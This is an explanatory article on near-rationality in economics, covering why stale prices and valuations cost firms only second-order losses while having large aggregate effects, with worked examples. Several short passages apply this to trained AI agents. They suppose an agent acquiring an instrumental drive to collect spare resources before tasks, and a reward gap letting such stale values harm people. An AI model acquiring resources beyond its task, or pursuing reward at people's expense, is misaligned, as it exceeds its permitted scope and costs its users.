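# Near-rationality, second-order losses and the persistence of outdated valuations

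## What is a stale valuation, and why does keeping it cost so little?

In economics, near-rationality is behaviour that falls short of the best available option by so little that the person or firm loses almost nothing. The American economists George Akerlof and Janet Yellen introduced the idea in 1985 to explain why firms leave prices and wages alone after conditions change, and why this can noticeably shift output and employment across an economy even though each firm gives up almost no profit.

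*Demand Disturbances and Aggregate Fluctuations* (Jones and Stock, 1987) restates the exact definition of the small loss that makes a response near-rational. When an outside shock of size ε arrives, the agent's response is near-rational if its welfare falls short of what full maximisation would have achieved by an amount that is "second order" in ε, meaning proportional to ε squared. Halving the shock cuts a second-order loss to a quarter, but only halves a first-order effect, which is proportional to the shock itself. In his 2001 Nobel lecture, Akerlof gave the example of a 5 percent rise in the money supply. The square of 0.05 is 0.0025, so a loss on that scale is apt to be small.

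In these stories, the firm keeps a decision rule, a fixed way of choosing that saves it the effort of working the matter out afresh each time. Posted prices and habits are decision rules, and so is a trained AI agent's policy, the mapping from situations to actions that its training produced. Akerlof draws on cognitive psychology to explain that people choose with simplified mental frames, and that their rules of thumb leave out factors that make only a small difference to profit or satisfaction. Jones and Stock cite the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter for a similar view of firms, which in the short run mostly follow fixed, simple procedures even when conditions change.

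### Means, ends and stored estimates

Many rules rest on an estimate of what something is worth, and a distinction from philosophy is useful for understanding these estimates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) defines intrinsic value as the value a thing has "for its own sake", and extrinsic value as any other value. Writers on artificial intelligence make a similar distinction about what an agent wants rather than what is good. A terminal value is something the agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental value is something it wants because it leads to something else.

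Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an everyday example in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*. Someone wants chocolate from a supermarket and has to drive there, so they put their car keys in their pocket. Then they hear on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate at that supermarket, and they take the keys out again. The keys haven't changed, but they were worth picking up only as a means of getting the chocolate. The LessWrong wiki entry *terminal vs instrumental* describes instrumental value as a nonlocal property, since the instrumental value of an event depends on its real or expected future.

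An ideal reasoner would not need to store instrumental values. Yudkowsky sketches one with four parts: a list of outcomes, a list of actions, a utility for each outcome, and the probability of each outcome given each action. His example is a sister with pneumonia, who has a 0.9 chance of living if she gets penicillin and a 0.3 chance if the reasoner does nothing. If her living has a utility of 1 and her death 0, the expected utilities of the two actions are 0.9 and 0.3, so the reasoner gives her penicillin without ever assigning a value to penicillin itself.

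Instrumental values become useful once a reasoner has to plan through intermediate steps. If some state B reliably leads to C, however B came about, treating B as worth having and looking for ways to get it saves a lot of computation. Yudkowsky calls instrumental value a "leaky abstraction", a programmer's term for a shortcut that works until the details it hides start to matter. Sometimes the reasoner has to discard the cached value and compute the real expected utility. Since instrumental values depend on beliefs about what causes what, they should change as soon as those beliefs do.

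A stale valuation is an agent's stored estimate of what something is worth that was right under earlier conditions and is now somewhat wrong. Yudkowsky remarks that people usually don't drive to the supermarket when they know that the chocolate is gone, and he is surely right, because that error is glaring. Suppose instead that the chocolate is still there, but a second shop has opened half a minute closer, and the driver still goes to the old one. The driver's terminal value, chocolate, hasn't changed. Only the estimate of how best to get it is slightly out of date, and as a result the drive takes half a minute longer than it needs to.

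The AI researcher Richard Ngo objects to dividing values neatly into instrumental and terminal ones in a forum comment, *An analogy that points at one way I think the instrumental/terminal goal distinction is confused*. His example is the genes for chlorophyll in plants, which evolution seldom modifies. No gene is really terminal, but treating these as "terminal" gives good predictions, since other genes evolve in ways that help pass them on. Some genes evolved first, selection then favoured later genes that were compatible with them, and the early ones are now hard to replace without breaking the later ones. Ngo thinks human values work in much the same way. If so, an old instrumental value can persist because other things have come to depend on it or because keeping it does little harm, and its persistence alone doesn't show which reason applies.

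Trained AI agents acquire their decision rules differently. The agent is typically a neural network, whose behaviour is determined by a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Its developers let it attempt tasks and give the results a score, called the reward. A training program estimates how small changes to the parameters would alter the expected reward, then moves them a small step in the direction that raises it. This is usually described as lowering a training loss by moving the parameters against the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to the parameters. Over many repetitions, training pushes each feature of the agent in some direction and with some strength, and this push is called the feature's training pressure. An agent can therefore acquire an instrumental value without anyone writing it into the network by hand. If an agent comes to favour, say,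 collecting spare resources before it starts a task, the likely reason is that such behaviour went along with high reward.

Suppose this preference suited the early tasks but is slightly wrong for the later ones. Further training might remove it. Or the loss from keeping it might be second order, and so small that the preference stays roughly unchanged until the agent meets conditions in which the old valuation matters a great deal. Near-rationality raises the question of which of these happens in AI. Akerlof and Yellen wrote about people and firms, so applying their argument to trained agents is an inference, and it has to start with why the loss is small.

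### Why the loss grows with the square of the error

Write V(x) for the payoff from choosing x, where x might be a price, a number of workers or the time to leave for the airport. Write x* for the choice that makes V as large as possible. The owner of the rule chooses x* + δ, so δ is the error. A smooth function near a given point is well approximated by its height, its slope and its bend at that point (this is a Taylor expansion), which gives

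V(x* + δ) ≈ V(x*) + V′(x*)·δ + ½·V″(x*)·δ²

The middle term is the one that would make the loss first order, and it is zero. If the slope V′ at x* were positive, a slightly larger x would pay more; if it were negative, a slightly smaller x would. Either way x* would not have been the best choice. The slope at the top of a smooth hill therefore has to be zero, and only the last term remains. V bends downward at its peak, so V″(x*) is negative. Calling its size h and rearranging,

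loss = V(x*) − V(x* + δ) ≈ ½hδ²

The number h is the curvature, or how steeply the loss grows around the optimum. The loss shrinks much faster than the error. With h = 2, errors of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 cause losses of 1, 0.01 and 0.0001 respectively.

A small change in the rule has little effect on the payoff only near the optimum, where the payoff is almost flat. With h still equal to 2, the first unit of error causes a loss of 1, but if the rule is already off by 10, one more unit raises the loss from 100 to 121. The argument therefore does not apply to a rule that was never close to the best one, or to one whose payoff has a cliff or a kink at the top, since the expansion needs a smooth peak inside the range of possible choices.

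Jones and Stock derive the same expression for a firm that employs the wrong number of workers. The gain the firm forgoes is half the squared error in hiring times a curvature term, which is the output price multiplied by the rate at which extra workers become less productive. They take the curvature at a point between the actual and the best level of hiring, which makes the formula exact. Their firm hires as many people as it needs to meet demand at the going wage, so its workforce changes a good deal and the rule isn't inertia. The rule is near-rational because the loss is small. They explain that hiring too many or too few workers changes both revenue and costs, and the two changes almost exactly cancel.

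Economics students know this flatness from the envelope theorem, which describes how the best attainable payoff changes when an outside condition r changes, such as the cost of a raw material. A change in r can affect that payoff directly, and also indirectly by leading the agent to choose a different x. Osborne's *Mathematical methods for economic theory* states that the indirect effect on the payoff's rate of change is zero, leaving only the direct effect.

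Osborne's short proof can be read as describing a stale rule. It holds fixed the choice that was best under the old condition r while the condition drifts to s. The old choice can never do better under s than the best choice for s, and at s = r it does exactly as well. The old choice's payoff minus the best choice's payoff is therefore never positive and reaches its maximum, zero, at s = r, so its slope there must be zero, provided the derivatives exist. Keeping the old choice thus causes no first-order loss as the drift begins. The theorem does not give the size of the loss after that, and finding it requires the expansion and its ½hδ² term. Osborne also points out that the best choice need not be unique or vary smoothly with conditions. In one of his examples it has a sharp corner at r = 0, and the theorem still holds there.

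Near-rationality relates the loss to the size of the shock, while ½hδ² relates it to the size of the error. The best choice usually moves roughly in proportion to a small shock, so an agent that doesn't adjust makes an error roughly proportional to the shock. A loss that grows with the square of the error therefore also grows roughly with the square of the shock.

### A firm that keeps its price

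A hypothetical firm, for example, sells 100 − p units at a price of p, and each unit costs 20 to make. Its profit is the margin times the quantity, (p − 20)(100 − p). Profit is highest at a price of 60, halfway between the unit cost and the price at which nobody buys. At that price, the firm sells 40 units at a margin of 40 and earns 1,600.

Now the unit cost falls and the firm leaves its price at 60.

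| Unit cost | Best price | Price error at 60 | Profit at 60 | Best possible profit | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 0 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 0 |
| 16 | 58 | 2 | 1,760 | 1,764 | 4 |
| 12 | 56 | 4 | 1,920 | 1,936 | 16 |
| 0 | 50 | 10 | 2,400 | 2,500 | 100 |

A fall in cost of 4 leaves the firm 4 short of a possible 1,764, about a fifth of one percent. Doubling the shock to 8 quadruples the loss to 16, out of 1,936. Even if production becomes free, which is about as large a shock to costs as one could ask for, the firm that does nothing loses 100 out of 2,500, or 4 percent. The curvature in this market is 2, so ½hδ² is just δ², and the loss column is the square of the error column. (The match is exact because profit here is a quadratic function of price. With other demand curves it would be approximate.)

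The second row shows the cancelling that Jones and Stock describe. At 60 rather than 58, the firm earns 2 more on each of the 40 units it still sells, a gain of 80. It also loses two sales that would have earned 42 each, or 84 in total, so its net loss is 4.

The table also illustrates the envelope theorem. When the cost falls from 20 to 16, a firm that keeps its old price saves 4 on each of 40 units, so its profit rises by 160. Choosing a new price would have added another 4. The firm therefore gets 160 of the possible 164, and it probably sees the year as a good one.

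The stale valuation is the value the firm places on a sale, which is a means to profit. Using the old cost, the firm treats a sale at 60 as worth 40, when it is now worth 44. The best price moves by half of any change in cost, so this error of 4 in the valuation leads to an error of 2 in the price. The firm's loss depends on what it does, and in another market the same mistaken valuation might lead to a larger or smaller error in its actions.

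### What keeps a cheap error in place

If changing the price were free and the firm knew the right one, it would correct the price to gain an extra 4 in profit, or even 0.04. A small loss therefore doesn't by itself explain why an outdated price persists. Some obstacle must also prevent the correction, and the flatness of the profit curve near its peak determines how large an error that obstacle can keep in place.

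Let c be a fixed cost of re-deciding, the same whether the change is large or small. Correcting the rule gains ½hδ² and costs c, so it pays only when ½hδ² exceeds c. Solving for the error, the rule stays in place as long as

|δ| < √(2c/h)

This is the correction threshold. In the example h = 2, so the threshold is the square root of c. With a correction cost of 10, the firm would leave price errors of up to about 3.2 uncorrected. It would keep its price if the unit cost fell to 16, because the loss would be only 4, but change it if the unit cost fell to 12, because the loss would be 16.

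The range of errors a firm tolerates grows with the square root of the cost of re-deciding. A cost of 10 is about 0.6 percent of the firm's original profit, yet it prevents any response to a fall in unit cost of up to 6.3, nearly a third. Cutting the cost of re-deciding by a factor of a hundred, to 0.1, narrows the range only by a factor of ten. Near an optimum, even a small cost of re-deciding can therefore leave a large error uncorrected. Greater curvature narrows the range because the loss rises more steeply as the error grows.

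N. Gregory Mankiw's *Small Menu Costs and Large Business Cycles* (1985), published the same year as Akerlof and Yellen's work, makes the parallel argument for the cost of changing prices. A monopolist sets its price one period ahead, based on a forecast of total demand in the economy. If demand turns out lower than forecast, the price is too high, and the firm can cut it only by paying a "menu cost" z, which covers things like printing new catalogues and telling the sales staff. It cuts the price if and only if the extra profit exceeds z. That extra profit is second order in the shock, since the firm would be moving back to the top of its profit curve.

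Mankiw's larger point was that the price cut has a first-order benefit to society, counting buyers as well as the firm. A monopolist's price is already above its costs, so when an excessive price prevents a sale, the buyer would have valued that unit at well above what it cost to make. For a 1 percent fall in demand, he calculated that the social benefit is 23 times the private benefit if the price elasticity is ten (a 1 percent rise in price cuts sales by about 10 percent), and over 200 times if the elasticity is two. So a menu cost that is trivial for the firm can block a price cut worth far more than z to the economy. After a rise in demand, by contrast, failing to raise the price reduces welfare by no more than the menu cost, and may even increase welfare.

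Mankiw's firms optimise fully, counting the menu cost z among their costs, so they are not near-rational in Akerlof and Yellen's sense. A firm that keeps an outdated price because z exceeds the gain from changing it has made no mistake. In Akerlof's description of his model with Yellen, some firms follow a rule of thumb and hold their prices constant, and the defence of this assumption is that it costs them so little. The two kinds of firm look alike after small shocks but behave differently after large ones, because the menu-cost firm changes its price once the gain exceeds z. *Relative-Price Changes as Aggregate Supply Shocks* (Mankiw and Ball, 1995) bases a theory of inflation on this tendency of firms facing costly price changes to adjust to large shocks but not to small ones.

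Small shocks can also add up, because the threshold applies to the gap between the firm's best price and the price it last set. With c = 10, the invented firm ignores a first fall in unit cost from 20 to 16. If the cost then falls to 12, the second shock is no bigger than the first, but the error in the price has reached 4, and the firm cuts its price by the full 4 at once.

The cost c can include more than printing. Akerlof mentions the considerable managerial cost of gathering, processing and sharing the information that goes into a price. A firm that has to pay for new catalogues can know the best price and still decide that the change isn't worth it. But if a firm's main expense is working out the best price, it can't know how much it is losing until it has paid for that work. It has to guess from the evidence it has whether a review would be worthwhile, so it may leave some errors above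 the threshold alone and spend money checking others that turn out to be trivial.

The weakness of the simple version is that it compares one period's loss with a cost the firm pays only once. If the shock lasts, a price that is wrong this year will be wrong next year too. Mankiw acknowledged in a footnote that firms' reactions probably depend on whether they see a contraction as temporary or permanent, but he left the dynamics out. Nath and Stretcher (2005) extended his model to the permanent case over several periods, in a paper with the same title, *Small Menu Costs and Large Business Cycles*. They found that it may take "relatively large" menu costs to dissuade firms from changing their prices.

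If the same error recurs for T periods and the firm doesn't discount the future, the total loss is T times ½hδ², and the threshold shrinks to √(2c/hT). In the invented market, a cost of 10 keeps errors of up to 3.2 in place for a single period. That limit falls to 1 over ten periods and to 0.1 over a thousand. Because small losses add up, how long a stale valuation lasts depends on whether the agent (or whoever corrects it) considers the total loss or only one period's loss.

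## How can a loss too small to notice have large effects?

A firm that keeps an old price loses little because that price is close to the best one for the firm, where the gains and losses from a small price change nearly cancel. They don't cancel in the same way for the firm's customers, workers or competitors, because the price was never the best one for them. The same error can therefore cost the firm a second-order amount while changing sales, jobs and other firms' prices by a first-order amount. Akerlof and Yellen built a model of a whole economy around this difference in *A Near-Rational Model of the Business Cycle, with Wage and Price Inertia* (1985), published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics.

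### An economy in which some firms do nothing

Each firm in the model sells a slightly different product, so it can raise its price without losing all its customers. Its sales depend on its price p relative to the average price p̄, and on how much the money supply M can buy at that average price:

sales = (p/p̄)^(−η) × (M/p̄)

The exponent η is the elasticity of demand. With η = 3, a firm that raises its relative price by 1 percent sells about 3 percent less. Firms produce with labour, and α is the elasticity of output with respect to labour. With α = 0.5, a firm that uses 1 percent more labour produces about half a percent more output.

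Workers put in more effort when their real wage (what their pay can buy) is higher. Each firm therefore picks the real wage that gets it the most effort for its money, which economists call an efficiency wage. In the model, this wage is high enough that some people who want jobs can't find them, so a firm can hire more workers without raising its pay. Employment then depends on how much firms want to produce.

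At the start, every firm has the best price and wage for its conditions. Then the money supply rises by a fraction ε. A fraction β of firms keep their old price and wage in money terms, while the rest set theirs to maximise profit, given that the others haven't changed. If β were zero, every price and wage would rise in proportion to the money supply, and production would not change. When some firms don't adjust, the average price rises by less than the money supply, so people can afford more goods and firms hire more workers to make them.

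Akerlof and Yellen then compare the derivatives of the profit gap and of employment at ε = 0. The profit gap is the difference between what an inert firm earns and what it would earn by maximising in the same economy. Its derivative is zero because the firm starts at the top of its profit curve. Profits do change by a first-order amount, since demand rises for everyone, but the change is the same for inert and maximising firms. Keeping the old wage is harmless for a similar reason. The wage buys slightly less once prices have risen, and effort falls a little, but a small departure from the most cost-effective wage has almost no effect on the cost of labour. The derivative of employment, however, is not zero.

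These derivatives describe only very small shocks, so Akerlof and Yellen also calculated the losses for shocks large enough to matter. With α = 0.5, η = 3 and half of the firms inert, a money shock that changes employment by 5 percent costs an inert firm 0.080 percent of its profits, or $800 for a firm that could have earned a million dollars. For a 10 percent change in employment, the loss is 0.306 percent. Doubling the change in employment therefore nearly quadruples the loss, as expected from the quadratic formula.

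An approximate solution, derived here from the model's equations, explains why the loss is so small. For each 1 percent rise in the money supply, the maximising firms raise their prices by about 0.4 percent. The average price rises by 0.2 percent and employment by about 1.7 percent, mostly at the inert firms, whose products have become relatively cheap. Raising employment by 5 percent therefore requires about 3 percent more money, which leaves the inert firms' prices only about 1.2 percent too low. At these elasticities, a price error of 1 percent costs roughly 0.06 percent of profit, and an error of 1.2 percent costs a little over 0.08 percent.

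Akerlof and Yellen hold the change in employment fixed, so an inert firm loses more when fewer firms are inert. Inert firms are the reason a money shock affects employment, and with fewer of them it takes a bigger shock to produce the same change. The average price also follows the money supply more closely, which leaves the remaining inert firms further from their best price. In the same approximation, if a quarter of the firms are inert rather than half, a 5 percent change in employment requires a money shock of about 4 percent rather than 3. The price error is 2.3 percent instead of 1.2, so the loss is almost four times as large.

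The largest loss that Akerlof and Yellen report for any combination of values is 5.046 percent of profits, which a manager might well notice. Very elastic demand, a case of high curvature, also raises the loss, because a slightly wrong price changes sales a lot when customers switch easily. The result is therefore strongest for firms with a fair amount of market power in an economy where many other firms are inert too, and much weaker for a lone inert firm facing strong competition.

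### When does a change in output do harm?

A large change in employment does not necessarily cause a large loss of welfare, as Akerlof and Yellen discuss in their companion paper, *Can Small Deviations from Rationality Make Significant Differences to Economic Equilibria?* (American Economic Review, 1985). In an economy without distortions, the last unit produced is worth exactly what it costs to make, and the last hour worked is worth exactly what the worker gives up for it. Producing slightly more or less therefore has no first-order effect on total welfare. If a distortion already exists, such as the monopoly price in Mankiw's model, total welfare changes in proportion to the number of units gained or lost.

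When the hypothetical firm kept its price at 60 as its unit cost fell from 20, its buyers lost much more than it did. Economists measure buyers' gains by consumer surplus, the difference between what the goods are worth to buyers and what they pay. In this market, consumer surplus is half the square of the quantity sold.

| Unit cost | Best price | Firm's loss from staying at 60 | Surplus buyers forgo | Combined loss |
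|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 58 | 4 | 82 | 86 |
| 12 | 56 | 16 | 168 | 184 |
| 0 | 50 | 100 | 450 | 550 |

The buyers' loss is first order, so it only about doubles when the shock doubles from 4 to 8. Its ratio to the firm's loss is therefore greatest for the smallest shocks, falling from about 20 to 1 in the first row to 4.5 to 1 in the last.

Most of the buyers' 82 would come from the firm. At a price of 58, buyers would pay 2 less for each of the 40 units they already buy, which would transfer 80 from the firm to them. The joint loss comes from the two units that the firm doesn't sell. Buyers value them at 59 each on average, and they would cost 16 each to make, so the buyers and the firm together forgo 2 × 43 = 86. The loss per unit is this large because the firm was charging 40 above its cost before anything changed.

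Suppose instead that a public utility sells the same good at cost, initially 20. Its unit cost falls to 16, but it is slow to change the price, so it sells 80 units when it should sell 84. More units are missing than in the monopolist's case, but they are worth only 18 on average to buyers and cost 16 to make, so the combined loss is just 8. If the cost falls by twice as much, to 12, the combined loss is four times as large, at 32. Society's loss is therefore also second order when there is no initial gap between price and cost.

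The distortion also determines whether inertia does harm or good. If the monopolist's unit cost rises from 20 to 24, its best price is 62. If it stays at 60, it again loses 4, but buyers are better off by 78 than at the higher price. The firm's error partly offsets its underproduction. Jones and Stock say the companion paper gives many microeconomic examples in which an action that costs the individual almost nothing brings large social costs or benefits.

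Akerlof and Yellen's business-cycle model has distortions of both kinds. Firms charge more than their costs, and the efficiency wage keeps some people out of jobs they would take at the going pay. A fall in the money supply therefore does first-order harm in the model, and a rise does first-order good.

Akerlof and Yellen also conjectured that near-rationality could matter without efficiency wages or market power, and Jones and Stock confirmed this for output and employment. In their model, markets are competitive and a maximising firm operates alongside a near-rational one. When demand rises, the near-rational firm's extra hiring pushes up the real wage. The maximising firm responds by cutting its own workforce, but this offsets only part of the extra hiring, and total employment rises by a first-order amount.

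The shift of workers between the two firms can be much larger than the change in total employment. In Jones and Stock's equations, its size depends on how readily people work more when wages rise and on how quickly extra workers become less productive. For example, if both elasticities are one half, a 1 percent rise in total employment comes with a 4 percent fall in employment at the maximising firm. If people won't work more at any wage, the economy can't meet a positive demand shock at all.

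This reallocation is wasteful because the two firms' last workers are no longer equally productive. In the basic competitive model the waste is only second order, since those workers were equally productive before the shock. Jones and Stock then add efficiency wages at the near-rational firm, which make its last worker more productive than the other firm's even before the shock. Because of this initial gap, moving workers between the firms has a first-order effect on output.

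For a trained AI agent, a comparable gap would be between the reward and what the agent's developers and users care about. If the two matched perfectly near the agent's current behaviour, an error that caused a second-order loss of reward would also cause people a second-order loss. If they already differed, a slightly outdated instrumental value could barely reduce the agent's reward but cause people a first-order loss. This is an inference from the economics, and Akerlof and Yellen make no claim about AI agents.

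### Why a few inert firms can hold back the rest

According to the approximate solution above, the average price rises by only a fifth as much as the money supply in the central case of Akerlof and Yellen's model, even though only half of the firms are inert. The maximising firms also limit their price increases, because a firm that raises its price while others keep theirs unchanged loses customers to them.

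Economists call choices strategic complements when a higher choice by others makes a higher choice best for you. They are strategic substitutes when a higher choice by others makes a lower one best for you. A simple rule covers both cases. Suppose that a firm's best price rises by φ percent for every 1 percent rise in the money supply, and by 1 − φ percent for every 1 percent rise in the average price. With φ below 1, prices are complements, and with φ above 1 they are substitutes. In Akerlof and Yellen's central case φ is 0.25. Solving for the average price after a 10 percent rise in the money supply gives these figures, which are a worked illustration and not results from their paper:

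| φ | Rise in average price if 10% of firms are inert | Rise if 50% are inert |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (substitutes) | 9.5% | 6.7% |
| 1 (no interaction) | 9.0% | 5.0% |
| 0.25 (complements) | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| 0.1 (strong complements) | 4.7% | 0.9% |

With φ = 1, each firm ignores the others, and the average price moves in proportion to the share of firms that adjust. With φ = 0.1, if a tenth of the firms don't adjust, they can hold the average price to no more than half of its full adjustment. With substitutes, the maximisers overshoot to make up for the inert firms, so the average ends up closer to its new level than the share of maximisers alone would bring it.

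John Haltiwanger and Michael Waldman analysed this difference in *Rational Expectations and the Limits of Rationality* (1985). They divided a population into sophisticated agents, who correctly anticipate what everyone will do, and naive agents, who don't. When agents gain from doing what others do, the naive ones have a disproportionately large effect on the outcome. When agents gain from avoiding each other, as drivers do when choosing between two roads, the sophisticated ones do, because they move wherever the naive ones have left room. Jones and Stock point out that the naive agents in these models need not be near-rational. They may be losing a great deal, so the result explains how an error spreads but not why anyone would keep making it.

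Ernst Fehr and Jean-Robert Tyran tested the idea in the laboratory in *Limited Rationality and Strategic Interaction* (2008). Participants played firms setting prices before and after a change in the money supply that they knew was coming. Under strategic substitutes, prices reached their new equilibrium extremely quickly. Under complements, they adjusted very slowly, and the real effects were relatively large. Fehr and Tyran traced much of the difference to expectations. Participants in the substitutes condition looked ahead and readily revised their price forecasts, while those in the complements condition expected prices to stay near their earlier level, so it made sense for them to adjust slowly too.

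Complementarity also affects the size of the private loss. When φ is small, a firm loses less by leaving its price unchanged if other firms do the same. In the price rule above, if no firm adjusts, each firm's price is off by φ times the money shock. Suppose the money supply rises by 4 percent and a 1 percent price error reduces a firm's profit by 0.06 percent. If φ is 0.25, the firm's price is 1 percent too low and it loses that 0.06 percent. If φ is 1, its price is 4 percent too low and it loses 0.96 percent, sixteen times as much.

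### Are small frictions enough on their own?

Much of the theory depends on whether φ is small, which is an empirical question. Ball and Romer (1990), in *Real Rigidities and the Non-neutrality of Money*, argue that small nominal frictions alone create only small effects of money on output. In their terms, a nominal friction is an obstacle to changing a price in money terms, such as a menu cost. A low φ is an example of a real rigidity, which is anything that makes firms reluctant to change their prices relative to other prices, or their wages relative to the price level.

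An ordinary labour market shows why the objection has force. Suppose that workers are reluctant to supply more labour, so that a 10 percent rise in the real wage increases the labour supplied by only 1 percent. After a rise in the money supply, all firms keep their prices unchanged and demand for their goods goes up by 3 percent. To get 3 percent more labour, they have to raise real wages by about 30 percent. A firm that was charging 100 for a product with labour costs of 80, and no other costs, would now be paying 104 to make it. It would lose money on every sale, so a trivial menu cost or a mild habit wouldn't stop it from raising its price.

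Ball and Romer's remedy is to combine the small friction with a real rigidity, since neither is sufficient alone. If changing prices is free and everyone maximises, a low φ makes no difference, because each firm's best price keeps rising with the others' until all have risen in proportion to the money supply. The nominal friction stops that process at the start, and the real rigidity keeps each firm's loss from not adjusting small, so together they can make money prices substantially rigid.

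Ball and Romer work this out for one real rigidity in the goods market and one in the labour market. In an earlier version of the paper, *Real Rigidities and the Non-Neutrality of Money* (1987), the examples were costs of adjusting real prices, imperfect customer information that makes demand respond more to price rises than to price cuts, and efficiency wages. When customers have imperfect information, a firm that raises its price loses many of its current customers, while one that cuts its price attracts few new ones because people elsewhere don't hear about it. Either change is therefore unattractive when other firms aren't changing their prices.

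Akerlof and Yellen's business-cycle model already included efficiency wages. Firms in the model can therefore hire more people at an unchanged real wage, without the 30 percent jump in labour costs. Ball and Romer's objection thus applies less to that model than to the looser claim people often draw from it, that any small friction can have large effects. The size of the shock that a given friction can absorb depends on how the rest of the economy responds.

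### Small errors that everyone shares

Amplification can also arise when people learn from each other, even if they have no desire to imitate each other. *The Social Cost of Near-Rational Investment* (Hassan and Mertens, 2011) examines this in a stock market. In the basic model, each household sees its own noisy signal about the future productivity of capital, along with the stock price, which reflects what all the other households think. Households understand the economy correctly except for a small error in their forecasts of productivity. Part of this error is common to all of them, so the average household is slightly too optimistic in some periods and slightly too pessimistic in others. A household could avoid the error with a little mental effort, but it chooses not to.

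When households are slightly too optimistic, they buy more stock and the price rises. Each household sees the higher price and can't tell whether the others have made an error or received good news. It reasonably allows for some good news, raises its own forecast and is willing to pay more. The price rises again, which leads to another round of revisions. If households give the average forecast a weight of w when they form their own, the rounds add up to

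total error in the average forecast = common error × 1/(1 − w)

With w = 0.9, the market multiplies the error households share by ten. Errors specific to one household cancel out in the average, so they don't affect the price.

The households know this happens, so they trust the price less. That is rational for each of them, but less of their private information then gets into the price, and everyone can learn less from it. A household that made the mental effort would have no better information than the rest. It would only remove its own small forecasting error, which is a second-order gain, even though the loss of information in the price is first order.

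Suppose, in their equations, that the common error is typically one hundredth as large as the variation in productivity. If private signals are about as noisy as productivity is variable, the market multiplies the common error by about 21, but only 4.5 percent of the variance in productivity is unpredictable to households. If the signals are ten times noisier, households rely mostly on the price. The multiplier is then about 47, which makes the error nearly half as large as the variation in productivity, and 68 percent of the variance is unpredictable. With no errors, the price would reveal productivity perfectly in both cases.

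Pooling information through the price would also be most valuable to society when private signals are very noisy. Hassan and Mertens show that households then have less reason to eliminate their own errors, because a household with poor information can't tell an error in the price from news and so has little chance of profiting from other people's errors. If avoiding errors takes the same mental effort, households therefore make larger errors when signals are noisier, which is also when those errors do more harm.

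Hassan and Mertens also put this mechanism into a full model of the economy and fitted it to data on output, asset prices and professional forecasts. In the 2016 revision of their paper, an individual household that avoided the small common errors would gain the equivalent of 0.13 percent of its lifetime consumption. If all other households became fully rational, the gain would equal 5.31 percent of permanent consumption, about forty times as much. They estimate that the amplified errors remove about half of the information in private signals from asset prices.

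Most of the 5.31 percent arises because households in the model dislike waiting to learn how the economy will do, and noisy prices make them wait longer. About 1.5 percentage points come from the extra risk of households ending up with different levels of consumption and leisure. If people value early news much less than the model assumes, the social loss would be considerably smaller, though it could still be many times the private loss.

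Hassan and Mertens acknowledge that other sources of noise in demand, such as investors who suddenly need cash, might give similar results. The households in their model also can't gather more information. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that noisier prices give investors more reason to do their own research, because investors can no longer learn everything from the market. That research would put some of the lost information back into prices.

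## Do people ignore small losses and correct large ones?

If near-rationality describes real behaviour, the losses people accept should be small, and people should abandon their rules of thumb once the losses grow. Consumer spending is a good place to start testing this because economists have a precise theory of what consumers ought to do. In the permanent income model, people base their spending on what they expect to earn over the long run. They save most of a one-off windfall, and they adjust their spending when they learn that their income will change rather than when the money arrives. Tests on aggregate US data rejected this model.

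Cochrane (1989), in *The Sensitivity of Tests of the Intertemporal Allocation of Consumption*, asked how much a consumer would lose by behaving in the ways that led these tests to reject the theory. In the economic environments the tests assumed, he replaced the best decision rule with alternatives and calculated the loss of utility in money. Under these alternatives, consumers reacted too much or too little to changes in income and interest rates, or ignored information. In the working-paper version, Cochrane put the cost of even large departures from the best rule, such as spending exactly one's current income, at about 1 cent to $1 per quarter. Adjusting consumption when a check arrives instead of when the consumer learns of it can cost a few cents.

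The quadratic formula makes these numbers less surprising. Suppose someone spends $3,000 a quarter on average, and their spending typically strays from its best level by a fraction d. With a standard (logarithmic) utility function, the loss is about ½d² of their consumption. Errors of 1 percent therefore cost 15 cents a quarter, and errors of 10 percent cost $15. National average income moves little from one quarter to the next, because one household's bad luck offsets another's good luck, so a consumer whose income followed it would make small errors by spending all of it. A worker with an unsteady job who did the same would make much larger errors.

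This objection doesn't rule out *near-rationality* if real households use better rules than spending everything. *Near-Rationality, Heterogeneity and Aggregate Consumption* (1995) models households that face large individual risks they can't insure against. The model matches the behavior of total US consumption only if these households follow a near-rational strategy. Each year, that strategy costs them 0.26 percent of consumption times their coefficient of relative risk aversion (a measure of how much they dislike uncertain consumption). With a coefficient of 2, the person who spends $3,000 a quarter would lose about $16 a quarter. That is well above Cochrane's dollar, but still only about half a percent of their spending.

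Cochrane proposed treating the range of behaviour with trivial utility costs as the "economic standard errors" of a model's predictions. Just as a statistical standard error measures how far an estimate might be off because of chance in the sample, this range measures how far behaviour might differ from the model's prediction because of small costs the model leaves out, such as the cost of transacting or keeping informed. He concluded that the theory makes no predictions for aggregate data that are robust to such costs. Rejecting the theory on those data therefore doesn't show that people make mistakes that matter to them. Nor does it show that they follow any particular near-rational rule, since a great many rules cost less than a dollar a quarter.

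### How much behaviour fits within a 1 percent loss?

Chetty (2009), in *Bounds on Elasticities with Optimization Frictions*, worked out how wide this range is for responses to prices and taxes. Let ε be the price elasticity that people's demand would have if nothing hindered them from adjusting. Suppose that they tolerate a loss of up to δ, measured as a share of their spending on the good. The amount they buy can then differ from the best amount, in either direction, by roughly

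√(2εδ)

This is the correction threshold from the simple model of a firm, with δ as the cost of correcting and 1/ε as the curvature. With an elasticity of 1 and a tolerated loss of 1 percent, people might buy up to about 14 percent too much or too little. Curvature and elasticity are linked because someone who loses a great deal by changing their consumption won't change it much when the price changes. In Chetty's example, a patient who needs a fixed dose of an essential medicine buys it at any price, so their elasticity is zero and they have no room for error.

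Researchers usually estimate an elasticity by comparing what people buy before and after a price change. If both amounts can be off by 14 percent, the estimate may be far from the true elasticity. Chetty calculated that with a 20 percent price change and an observed elasticity of 0.2, the true elasticity could be more than 2. With a 40 percent change, it could be at most 0.85. The larger change is more informative because it moves the best choice further without widening the range of tolerable errors, which depends only on ε and δ.

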